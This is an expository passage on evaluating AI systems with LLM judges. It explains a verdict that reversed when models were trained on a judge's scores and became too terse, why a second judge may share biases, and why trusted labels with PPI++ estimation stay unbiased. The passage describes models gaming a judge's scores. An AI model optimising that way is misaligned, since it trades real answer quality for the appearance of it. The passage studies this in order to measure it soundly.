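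Training on a judge can't fully explain the reversed verdict, because the verdict also reversed for the one model without that training. The two judges rewarded different things, and a third judge would not have settled which was right. The researchers instead used checklists and exact answers, which showed that training on the judge's scores had made the models say too little.

A separate judge may share the first one's biases, in which case both scores rise together. Trusted labels for a random sample of the trained system's answers are safer, because the PPI++ estimate then stays unbiased however much training has changed the judge's errors. The developer has to collect these labels after training and shouldn't use them to choose between many versions of the system, because that would optimise the system for the final test as well.
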